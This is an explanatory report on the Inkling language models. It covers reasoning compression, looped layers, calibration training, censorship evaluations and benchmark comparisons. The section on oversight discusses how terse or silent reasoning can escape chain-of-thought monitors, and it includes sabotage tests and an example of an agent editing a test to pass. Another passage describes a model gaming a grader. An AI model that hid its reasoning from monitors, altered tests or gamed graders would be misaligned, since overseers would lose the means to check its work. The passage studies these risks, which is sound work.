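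Inkling's reasoning may lack full sentences even at an effort of 0.99, where training presumably penalized length only lightly. The same weights produce the reasoning at every setting, and habits of this sort seem to spread beyond the conditions in which a model learned them. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained to write shorter reasoning on math problems also wrote shorter reasoning on kinds of tasks that the training had not included.

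Li and colleagues used a more selective penalty than the one the lab has described. They penalized a long attempt only if the model could already solve the problem and had also produced a shorter solution, so that the model would not learn to skip reasoning it needed. Responses became 20 to 40 percent shorter, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

Thinking Machines Lab pointed to a similar effect in the training of SWE-1.7, a model from Cognition, which makes AI coding agents. This second case makes it less likely that the terse style is a quirk of Inkling's architecture or of its borrowed examples. It is weaker evidence that such a style arises without pressure on length, because Cognition also wanted efficiency and titled its report on the model "Frontier Intelligence at a Fraction of the Cost".

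### Shorter wording and less reasoning

A model can shorten its chain of thought by wording each step more briefly or by writing down fewer steps. For 17 times 23, a wordy version might be "First I will multiply 17 by 20, which gives me 340. Then I need to multiply 17 by 3, and that is 51. Adding these together, I get 391." A terse version is "17×20=340, 17×3=51, total 391." It has fewer than half the words, but a reader can still check every step. If the model writes only "391", a reader has no steps to check and can't tell whether the model calculated the answer or remembered it.

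The lab described the first kind of change, in wording. But a penalty per token rewards both kinds equally, and the lab did not report how much each contributed to the shortening. The lab could find out by counting the separate steps, as well as the tokens, in Inkling's solutions to problems that the model solved both early and late in training.

The startup Caveman produced a clear case of the second kind with one of the lab's later models, Inkling 2 Mini. Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026) describes training the model further so that it would stop checking answers it already had and returning to dead ends. In Caveman's own tests on nine benchmarks, at a high effort setting, the altered model used 43.1 percent fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy was 100.5 percent of the original's. The extra half percent is probably noise, since the company ran almost all of the tests only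 once.

At low effort the saving was smaller, 26.4 percent, and accuracy fell to 95.6 percent of the original's. That fits the idea that a model writes a lot it doesn't need at high effort but mostly useful text at low effort. It also shows that the lab's training had left a lot of repetition in Inkling 2 Mini's reasoning. Penalizing tokens evidently doesn't remove all unnecessary reasoning, and some of what it does remove may be useful to a person reading it.

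### What terse reasoning does to oversight

When a model reasons in ordinary language, its overseers can inspect its reasoning as well as its actions. If a coding agent writes "the test is hard to pass, so I will edit the test", a person or a second AI model reading along can catch it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this kind of monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety, though an imperfect one that will miss some misbehavior. They also warned that the ability to monitor reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

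Penalizing token use is one such decision. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* lists length penalties that push models to compress their reasoning among the reasons monitoring may get worse over time. It found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that see only a model's actions, and that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. The finding about length doesn't prove that shortening is harmful. A long chain may be easier to monitor because it contains more steps, and a model can drop articles such as "the" without removing any steps.

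The lab's statement that Inkling's reasoning remained comprehensible also does not show that monitors can still rely on it. Reasoning is comprehensible if a reader can follow it, but monitoring also requires it to include whatever led the model to act as it did. For example, "Tests fail. Edit config. Pass." is clear but omits why the model chose to edit the configuration, which an overseer may need to know. The lab reported no test of monitorability in Inkling's announcement or model card.

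Inkling's terse reasoning may stay readable. The model learned to reason from human language and other models' worked solutions, which already contain a clipped style like that of lecture notes, whereas it would have to invent a private code. An answer also depends on earlier steps, so garbling them risks making it wrong. But no reward has ever depended on whether a human can read the chain of thought. Inkling's good grammar came from the training text and declined once extra tokens were penalized. Readability is just as weakly protected, so longer training or a higher token penalty could reduce it too.

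If that happens, the damage may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) proposed an extra stage of post-training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, an observer who hasn't read its reasoning has one bit of uncertainty about the answer. Reading the reasoning removes the whole bit if it always makes the coming answer clear, and none of it if the reasoning looks the same in both cases.

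The method needs no labeled examples of bad behavior. It also uses no monitor during training, which avoids the known danger that a model trained against a monitor may learn to hide its misbehavior. Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through compression, and monitoring improved in every case. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. One remaining problem is that reasoning can be highly informative about what a model will do and still misstate why. Because Inkling's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware could try the method on it.

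### The monitorability tests on Inkling 2 Mini

In November 2026 the lab ran its own monitorability tests on Inkling 2 Mini, whose design makes the problem more acute. The model, released on November 20, is a looped transformer with 24 layers. Each token goes through the middle 12 layers three times before the model produces the next one. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) explains that the model does more reasoning per token this way, so it needs fewer tokens to reach the right answer. The extra passes produce no text, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought can't see what the model works out in them.

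To measure the effect, the lab trained and released a research model with the same number of layers but an adjustable number of passes. It can be asked the same questions with one, three or five passes while its weights stay the same, so any difference in behavior must come from the looping. *「TML-d24-varloop-research-GGUF」VLMモデル* (2026), an article on Local Model Watch, a Japanese site that follows open-weight models, reproduced some of the lab's benchmark results for the research model.

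| Test | 1 pass | 3 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (long coding tasks) | 0.7% | 47.4% | 48.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 56.3% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 29.4% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| MMMU Pro (college questions with pictures) | 63.6% | 71.4% | 73.2% |

Results improved greatly from one pass to three, especially on long coding tasks, but only a little from three to five. The lab also said that looping did not help on tests of factual knowledge, which depends mostly on how many parameters a model has.

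For monitoring, the main measure was the model's time horizon when it has to answer without a chain of thought. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. It rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has suggested that companies compare this kind of ability with a model's overall ability, as an indirect measure of how far monitoring can be trusted. A model that needs to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems will probably also need to do so to plan something harmful, but this argument weakens as the model becomes able to do more without writing out its reasoning.

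Looping therefore more than doubled the length of the tasks the research model could do without writing out its reasoning, but only to tasks that take a person 37 seconds. The coding work these models do takes far longer, and the model still depends on written reasoning for it. The figure may be higher in larger models or with more passes. On a test of serial reasoning, where each step builds on the last, the research model kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as it had trained with.

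The lab also found that the written reasoning became shorter as the number of passes increased, but stayed legible throughout. A token penalty would encourage this shortening, since a model that can do a step without writing it down uses fewer tokens. Looping and token penalties may therefore reinforce each other, and a developer who uses both has more reason to test for monitorability than one who uses either alone.

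Inkling 2 Mini's reasoning gets shorter with more passes, but the model still writes a lot compared with other models. *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, gives an average of about 152,000 output tokens per task. That is 38 percent more than Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B used for the same overall score, though Inkling 2 Mini used far less computation.

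Finally, Thinking Machines tested whether the model would sabotage its work when acting as an agent, and found no upward trend in sabotage as it added passes. The comparison between one pass and three is somewhat reassuring, because the model became far more capable without becoming more inclined to sabotage. The comparison between three and five is weaker evidence, since the model's abilities hardly changed. The model is also an easy case because it is small and has no particular reason to do harm. Sabotage tests will be more informative on larger looped models, which are better able to hide sabotage.

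Outsiders can already read the reasoning of the lab's larger second-generation model. *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), from another testing company, Vals AI, covers 2,655 runs on 13 benchmarks and reports how often the model swore in its chain of thought. The word "fuck" appeared in 50 runs, mostly long ones that failed, and two runaway runs accounted for 241 of its 316 appearances. These results show that the reasoning was still in recognizable English after another large round of reinforcement learning, and that it could reveal when a run was going badly. They don't show whether a monitor would catch deception.

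## Training for calibration, factual accuracy and uncensored answers

Thinking Machines Lab used some of Inkling's reinforcement learning to train it to express the right amount of confidence, follow complex instructions without making up facts, and answer directly on subjects that governments censor. The lab calls these qualities the model's "epistemics". In the lab's tests, Inkling predicted events about as well as several leading closed models. In outside tests, it still guessed too often when it lacked the facts to answer.

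### Rewarding honest probabilities

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. To train Inkling to be well calibrated, the lab collected a large set of questions about real events whose outcomes were already known, and scored the model's predictions with proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

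The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A model that says 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is p and the model says q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

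The last term, p(1 − p), reflects how unpredictable the event is, and the model can't change it. The other term is zero only when q = p. For an event with a probability of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 if the model predicts 0.7, 0.25 if it predicts 0.9 and 0.30 if it predicts 1.

Other rules that look reasonable lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square. When the true probability is 0.7, the average penalty would be 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so training would teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

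The lab has not said which proper scoring rules it used or how many questions it used. A similar project by one of its customers, the forecasting company Mantic, is better documented. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" The questions dated from August 2024 to December 2025, after the model's original training data ended, so Mantic had answers that the model could not have learned from that data.

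Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because training was less stable with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If an event happens, a model that gave it a 1 percent chance loses 4.6 points, and one that gave it a 0.01 percent chance loses 9.2. The Brier penalty is close to 1 in both cases, so a single very wrong forecast can't dominate a training update.

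The trained model's score on unseen tournament questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. On that scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50 percent scores 0. Always answering 18.8 percent, the share of such questions that resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, scores 22.3. A forecaster who does this may be well calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, so a good score requires knowledge as well as calibration.

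Training a model with a proper scoring rule does not guarantee that it will be calibrated. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) states that reinforcement learning on such rules should produce calibrated forecasters in principle but makes calibration worse in practice. Calibrated forecasts earn the best expected score, but training may not find the strategy that produces them. Inkling's calibration therefore has to be judged from its results.

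### Inkling's forecasts

The lab reported results on ForecastBench and Prophet Arena, two tests with questions about real events. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index where higher is better, while Prophet Arena reports the Brier score itself, so lower is better.

| Model | ForecastBench, no search | ForecastBench, with search | Prophet Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 61.1 ± 0.79 | 63.7 ± 0.82 | 0.1617 |
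| GPT-5.5 | 59.1 ± 0.41 | 64.7 ± 1.28 | 0.1598 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.6 ± 0.99 | 58.6 ± 0.66 | 0.1605 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1 ± 0.56 | 64.3 ± 1.05 | 0.1594 |
| Grok 4.3 | 61.7 ± 0.54 | 63.2 ± 0.82 | 0.1715 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.1 ± 0.54 | – | 0.1675 |

Without web search, Inkling was level with Gemini and Grok, and ahead of the other three by more than the error margins. With search, its error margin overlapped with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini and Grok, and only Claude was clearly worse. Search raised GPT-5.5's score by 5.6 points and Inkling's by 2.6, which eliminated Inkling's lead over GPT-5.5.

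Inkling came fourth of six on Prophet Arena, for which the lab gave no error margins. The other models ranked very differently on the two tests. Grok had the highest ForecastBench score without search and the worst score on Prophet Arena, while Claude was last on ForecastBench and third on Prophet Arena. The results support placing Inkling in the same group as these closed models, but not giving it a precise rank within that group.

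The lab's forecasting results are harder to judge in absolute terms. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets, calculates that a forecaster who copied the market price shown with each question would score 70.93. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, score 4.67 points more. But the analysis also reports that the index is not comparable across dates, because the superforecasters' published figure fell 4.7 points in four months while their underlying adjusted score stayed the same. The lab's figures come from a single two-week period, so they can be compared with one another but not directly with 70.93.

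The lab ran these tests between June 30 and July 13 on a different checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from the one it released, and it did not say how the two differed. The released model may forecast better or worse, and anyone with the hardware could repeat the tests to find out.

### Two graders for longer answers

During reinforcement learning, the lab used two automated graders for complex instructions, such as requests for advice, because a response may contain dozens of claims to check, unlike a forecast, which has one outcome. The rubric grader compares each response with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The claims grader checks each factual statement and deducts points for any it finds wrong or unsupported.

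A model can game the rubric grader by listing many plausible facts in the hope that some are on the checklist. Suppose a user asks why a bridge collapsed, and the checklist has five points. One answer makes four claims, all true, and covers four of the points. Another makes 20 claims, six of them false, and covers all five. The rubric grader prefers the second. If the claims grader then takes off a tenth of the total mark for each false claim, the first answer keeps its 0.8 and the second drops from 1.0 to 0.4. (These numbers are invented, as the lab hasn't said how it combined the two grades.)

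The claims grader would not work well alone either, because the model could avoid false claims by making no claims. The checklist rewards informative answers.

The claims grader searches the web instead of relying only on its own knowledge. A grader working from memory would make many of the same mistakes as the model it was grading, and would reward them. But a search can fail to confirm true statements that are hard to find online. Thinking Machines Lab said that the two graders together made Inkling more helpful and reduced its hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but it published no measurements of either effect.

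### When to say "I don't know"

Neither grader directly trains a model to admit uncertainty, so the lab added training data for that purpose. Most of it was short factual questions, with rewards that favored answering only when the model was likely to be right.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs w points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect p − w(1 − p) points from answering. This is more than zero only if

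p > w / (1 + w)

With a penalty of w = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure. With w = 3, it should be more than 75 percent sure. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess, as a student should on an exam that doesn't deduct points for mistakes. The lab has not disclosed its penalty.

Users want more caution in some situations than in others. A doctor checking a dosage may prefer no answer to a wrong one, while someone stuck on a crossword wants the best guess. Some training prompts therefore encouraged hedging and others forbade it, so that Inkling would learn to follow the user's preference.

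### How often Inkling guesses

Omniscience, Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, shows how well this training worked. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to w = 1. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) reports an accuracy of 40 percent and a hallucination rate of 63 percent for Inkling.

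The second figure is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that 63 percent of Inkling's answers were false. Out of every 100 questions, Inkling got 40 right and 60 not right, and it gave a wrong answer to 63 percent of those 60, or about 38. The score is therefore

40 − 0.63 × 60 ≈ 2

Inkling avoided a wrong answer on the remaining 22 or so questions, typically by declining. When it answered, it was right only about half the time (40 out of 78).

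This means the model guessed too often for this test. It must have been able to answer some of the 78 questions reliably, so its success rate on the others was below the 50 percent needed to break even. Suppose there were 30 questions it could answer reliably, and it got 27 of them right. It would then have got 13 of the other 48 right and 35 wrong. By declining those 48, it would have scored 24 instead of 2.

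Most other open-weight models also scored near zero. Thinking Machines Lab's table, which uses Artificial Analysis's figures, lists Kimi K2.6 at 6, GLM-5.2 at 4, Nemotron 3 Ultra at −1, Kimi K2.5 at −8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at −10. The closed models scored far higher than Inkling, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 22, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 33 and Claude Fable 5 at 40. Inkling's training for abstention may have helped it score higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which got more questions right on SimpleQA Verified, another factual test (57.0 percent against 43.9).

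A model can forecast well and still guess this often because a forecasting test requires it to give a probability, while Omniscience lets it choose whether to answer a factual question. It could estimate its chance of being right at only 30 percent and answer anyway. If the lab's penalty for wrong answers was small, say w = 0.25, training would have rewarded that choice, because the threshold for answering would be 20 percent.

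The rest of the training may also have encouraged guessing. In mathematics and coding, a wrong solution usually gets the same reward as no solution, so trying can only help. Millions of such attempts could outweigh a smaller dataset that rewards the model for not guessing.

Another possibility is that Inkling judges its own knowledge poorly, even though it judges world events well. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) cites earlier work by Tian and colleagues, who found that the confidence a model states often differs from the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer, so training one kind of confidence may leave the other unchanged.

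One could distinguish these explanations by asking Inkling to give a probability with each Omniscience answer. If about 30 percent of the answers it rates at 30 percent are correct, its stated probabilities are accurate even when it is guessing, and a developer could probably fix the problem with an instruction or some fine-tuning. If it gives 80 percent to answers that are right only 30 percent of the time, the problem would be harder to fix. No one has published this test for Inkling.

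Inkling-Small's results show that raising accuracy and reducing hallucination are separate improvements. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) gives Inkling-Small a score of −9. Its hallucination rate was 57 percent, slightly lower than Inkling's, but it answered only 31 percent of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis noted that low accuracy is typical of models with fewer total parameters.

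Inkling 2 Small guesses much less than Inkling-Small on Omniscience 1.1, a newer version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

| Omniscience 1.1 | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 77% | 53% |
| Accuracy | 32% | 34% |
| Hallucination rate | 61% | 27% |
| Score | −9 | 16 |

Inkling's hallucination rate of 63 percent and Inkling 2 Small's 27 percent are not strictly comparable, because they were measured on different versions of the test. Inkling-Small's rate was 57 percent on the old version and 61 percent on the new one, a change far too small to explain the gap between the other two models.

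Inkling 2 Small attempted 24 fewer questions out of every 100 than Inkling-Small but got two more right. Declining questions at random would have reduced its right answers too, so it seems to have selectively declined many of the questions it would have gotten wrong. It also has more than twice as many parameters, so some of the improvement could come from greater knowledge. The result still suggests that training could correct the guessing, whatever the lab changed.

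### Censored subjects

Thinking Machines Lab had a particular reason to train against censorship. Some of Inkling's training examples came from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and Chinese companies must follow content rules on some political subjects. If those examples contained evasions or official positions, Inkling could have learned them. The risk may depend on what language the examples were in, which the lab hasn't disclosed. NIST, the US standards agency, found that an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

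Thinking Machines Lab wrote that it trained Inkling to answer directly on subjects that may be censored. As evidence, it said that Inkling "exhibited strong patterns of censorship non-compliance" on Cognition's Propaganda and Censorship Eval, meaning that the model did not go along with censorship. This is weak evidence because the lab gave no score, examples or comparison with other models.

Cognition says its wider trustworthiness evaluation tests whether a model repeats propaganda, carries out problematic requests, or writes less secure code depending on whom it is working for. The last of these is a subtle harm, since a model could answer every political question well and still leave security holes in the software it writes for certain customers.

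The published numbers are for other models. Cognition (2026) reported that Kimi K2.7 completed 87 percent of tasks that other models refuse because of human-rights concerns. Cognition built its coding model SWE-1.7 on Kimi K2.7, and said that extra training for trustworthiness had brought SWE-1.7 level with American models. In Cognition's tests of one surveillance task, Kimi K2.7 did the work in all eight attempts and SWE-1.7 refused in all eight. Eight attempts are enough to show a large difference, but too few to estimate a refusal rate reliably. A model that refuses 70 percent of the time would refuse eight times in a row in about 6 percent of tests.

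Cognition sells SWE-1.7, so it benefits from showing that a Chinese base model can be made trustworthy. If Cognition's results hold, they are encouraging for Inkling, which took only training examples from a Kimi model, whereas SWE-1.7 started from a Kimi model's weights. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports a similar conclusion from the San Francisco AI company CTGT.

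*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) later tested Inkling and 24 other models on hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China, in five languages. Ozerov, who works for Vals AI, scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most). His chart appears to list the models from most to least pro-China, and Inkling is 19th, between Claude Opus 5.5 and the German model Kolibri-1. All ten Chinese models are higher on the list, including Kimi K3 in fourth place, so learning from Kimi's examples did not give Inkling the political answers typical of Chinese models.

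The scale measures agreement with the Chinese government, not accuracy. Ozerov counted an answer as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, described the government favorably by Western liberal-democratic standards, or sided with government authority.

Ozerov also found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions, but often endorse the official position when they answer. Training a model to answer directly would therefore not be enough to remove political bias, because a direct answer can still be propaganda. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favorable to China when he asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, though the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. Testing Inkling only in English may therefore not show how it would answer users in Chinese.

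## The lab's own benchmark results for Inkling and Inkling-Small

Inkling scores above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and below the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on reasoning, coding and tool use, according to Thinking Machines Lab's figures. Two weeks after releasing Inkling, the lab released Inkling-Small, which is less than a third of the size and matched or beat Inkling on most of the same tests.

### Reasoning, coding and tool use

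Thinking Machines Lab published these scores with the model. They are percentages of tasks or questions, and higher is better.

| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions, no tools) | 29.7 | 26.6 | 35.9 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 77.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 82.2 |
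| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs, often across several files) | 54.3 | 46.4 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (jobs on a computer's command line) | 63.8 | 56.4 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| MCP Atlas (jobs that need several outside tools) | 74.1 | 44.7 | 68.1 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 81.8 |
| IFBench (obeying exact instructions) | 79.8 | 81.4 | 76.0 | 73.3 | 63.5 | 72.7 |

The coding tests require the model to finish a piece of work rather than answer questions. In one example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the model has to train a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier must be smaller than 150 megabytes and be right on at least 62 percent of reviews that the model can't see. A model gets no credit for a task if it fails any of the task's checks.

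The lab's full table gives scores for Inkling, Nemotron and GLM-5.2 on 14 measures of reasoning, coding, tool use and knowledge. Inkling beat Nemotron on 13 of them but beat GLM-5.2 on only two, IFBench and SimpleQA Verified (a test of factual recall). The best closed models were further ahead, and Claude Fable 5 led Inkling by almost 26 points on SWE-bench Pro.

Kimi K2.5 is also a useful comparison because it generated some of the examples on which Inkling was first trained to answer. The two models score almost the same on Humanity's Last Exam (29.7 and 29.4 percent) and SWE-bench Verified (77.6 and 76.8). Inkling leads by about 10 points on MCP Atlas and IFBench, and by more than 12 on Terminal-Bench. Kimi's examples alone therefore do not explain Inkling's skill with tools. That skill most likely came from later reinforcement learning, although the two models also had different pretraining.

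Inkling did best against the closed models on IFBench, where it beat all three that the lab listed. The test measures how well a model follows 58 kinds of constraint that a program can check, such as how often a word must appear. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in the table on four of the other five tests and the lowest on this one, so IFBench evidently measures something narrower than general usefulness. Inkling's score is encouraging for developers whose software needs output in an exact format, but it is weak evidence that Inkling understands what people want better than Claude does.

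### How the lab ran the tests

The lab ran Inkling at a thinking effort of 0.99 and let it use up to 256,000 tokens per attempt on coding tests. It also listed the closed models at high or maximum settings, so the table compares models near their best and doesn't show what a customer gets for a given amount of money. In Vals AI's runs of Terminal-Bench, Inkling used 2.58 million tokens per task, compared with 1.28 million for Nemotron and 0.69 million for GLM-5.2. These totals appear to include text that the model rereads at every step. The lab's claim that Inkling needs a third of Nemotron's tokens applies at the effort where Inkling reaches Nemotron's score, so the claim and Vals AI's results can both be true.

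Terminal-Bench is the least reliable comparison in the table. The lab ran Inkling in its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools. For other models, it used their makers' published scores when it could and otherwise ran them in its own harness. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* explains that each score reflects both the model and the harness, because the harness can affect results so much. On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent in OpenAI's Codex and 78.2 percent in Terminus 2, a plain harness from the benchmark's developers.

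Vals AI ran all of the models in Terminus 2.

| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Lab's table | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.6% | 80.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.7% | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 71.3% | 53.6% |
| Inkling | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 56.4% | 50.9% |

Inkling went from seven points ahead of Nemotron to three points behind. With 89 tasks and three attempts at each, that deficit is only nine successes out of 267, so the two models seem about level on this test when they use the same harness. GLM-5.2's lead over Inkling is about the same in both columns (19 and 20 points), so it doesn't depend on who ran the test.

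The harness can't explain all of these drops. According to Hugging Face's *Add Terminal-Bench 2.1 evaluation results*, GLM-5.2's 82.7 percent came from Anthropic's Claude Code harness, but the model also scored 81.0 percent in Terminus 2. Vals AI also used Terminus 2, but its score was 13 points lower. Time may be part of the reason, because a slow connection to a model can lower its score when tasks are timed. Vals AI applies a time limit, and FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2* reports that the model's maker allowed four hours per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 55 percent for Inkling, between the lab's figure and Vals AI's.

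In a few Terminal-Bench runs, Inkling found a published solution through web search. The lab scored these runs as zero, which is stricter than excluding them. If a model solved 57 of 89 tasks on its own and looked up the answers to two more, scoring those two as zero gives 64.0 percent, while excluding them gives 65.5 percent. The rule may therefore have slightly lowered Inkling's score relative to models whose makers were more lenient. It can't detect solutions that a model saw during training, which is a risk for any benchmark with public tasks.

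On SWE-bench Verified, the lab gave Inkling only a command line and again used the other makers' own scores. Some of those makers may have used better tools, so the comparison probably doesn't favor Inkling. They may also have run slightly different sets of tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, though leaving out a few faulty ones hardly changes a score. Chance matters more, because with 500 tasks a score near 78 percent has a standard error of about 2 points. Inkling's deficit of 2.4 points against GLM-5.2 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but its deficit of nearly 8 points on SWE-bench Pro is harder to attribute to chance. Vals AI measured 75.5 percent for Inkling on a subset of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, which is reasonably close to the lab's figure.

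The MCP Atlas scores are uncertain for another reason. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), published two weeks after the first table, lists Inkling's score as 76.0 percent on all tasks and 78.8 percent on the public ones, instead of 74.1. The lab did not explain the change. GLM-5.2's 77.8 percent is not labeled with the set of tasks it covers. If it covers the public ones, Inkling is slightly ahead. Inkling leads Nemotron by about 30 points in either case.

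Humanity's Last Exam gives the fairest comparison because the lab took every model's no-tools score from a single outside tester, Artificial Analysis. It did the same for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Inkling scored 87.2 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 89.5. The outside tester's scores for GLM-5.2 are close to its maker's own, which NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* lists as 40.5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam and 91.2 percent on GPQA Diamond. Inkling's weakness in hard reasoning compared with GLM-5.2 is therefore well established.

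### Blind votes on web apps

Thinking Machines Lab also cited Design Arena, where people compare two web apps without knowing which model built each one. The lab reported that Inkling ranked among the strongest open-weight models there.

These votes measure something different from Terminal-Bench. Voters judge whether an app looks good and seems to work, and they may miss faults that an automatic check would find. The ranking is therefore most relevant to customers who want simple websites, while Terminal-Bench is the better guide for long technical jobs.

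### A smaller model that caught up

The lab released the final version of Inkling-Small on July 30, 2026. It has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. It has the same number of experts as Inkling but 42 layers instead of 66. Each token takes 24 billion operations, compared with 82 billion for Inkling, by the lab's rule of two operations per active parameter. The compressed version of Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes of memory and fits on one Nvidia B300 chip, while Inkling's needs four.

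The lab had published scores for a preview version on July 15, so readers can see what changed in the last two weeks.

| Test | Inkling | Inkling-Small, preview | Inkling-Small, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.7% | 29.6% | 31.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.2% | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.6% | 77.4% | 80.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.3% | 53.2% | 55.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 52.7% | 64.7% |
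| IFBench | 79.8% | 83.4% | 82.2% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 43.9% | 20.9% | 20.6% |

The final Inkling-Small model's leads over Inkling are mostly small but consistent. Thinking Machines Lab reported that Inkling-Small scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam at every level of thinking effort. Inkling scored slightly higher on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition (97.1 percent against 95.5) and far higher on factual recall.

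The lab gave several reasons for the smaller model's progress. It began training Inkling-Small later, with a better mix of pretraining data and an improved training recipe. It then used Inkling as a teacher in a method called on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, the student copies text that the teacher wrote, much as Inkling copied Kimi's answers. The student then never practices recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher's text doesn't contain them. In on-policy distillation the student writes the attempts itself, and the teacher's probabilities serve as a grade for every token:

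penalty = ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)

Suppose the student is completing "17 times 3 is" and gives "51" a probability of 0.6 and "41" a probability of 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.99 and 0.01. If the student writes "41", the penalty is ln(40), or about 3.7. If it writes "51", the penalty is about −0.5, which is a small reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole solution a zero without showing where it went wrong, but this method penalizes the wrong number itself. andrewzh112, in *Vibe Research*, credits an earlier Thinking Machines Lab blog post by Kevin Lu and colleagues with renewing interest in the method.

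Distillation trains a student model to imitate its teacher, so it doesn't easily explain why Inkling-Small outscored Inkling. The preview of Inkling-Small was already slightly ahead of Inkling on GPQA Diamond and IFBench, perhaps because of its better pretraining. After the preview, the lab continued reinforcement learning on coding tasks for two weeks. The Terminal-Bench score rose by 12 points and both SWE-bench scores by almost 3, while factual recall did not change. The score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 2 points, so some of the benefit may have carried over to questions unrelated to code.

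The lab measured Inkling-Small's Terminal-Bench gain with its own harness, but the smaller model also scored at least as high as Inkling in outside tests. Artificial Analysis gave both models 55 percent, and Vals AI measured 55.1 percent for Inkling-Small and 47.6 percent for Inkling.

### What size still buys

The lab's two model cards allow a wider comparison of size with recall and coding, using other open-weight models.

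| Model | Total parameters | SimpleQA Verified | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 230 billion | 13.5% | 79.9% |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 20.6% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 34.1% | 79.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 310 billion | 16.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 26.0% | 76.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 32.4% | 70.7% |
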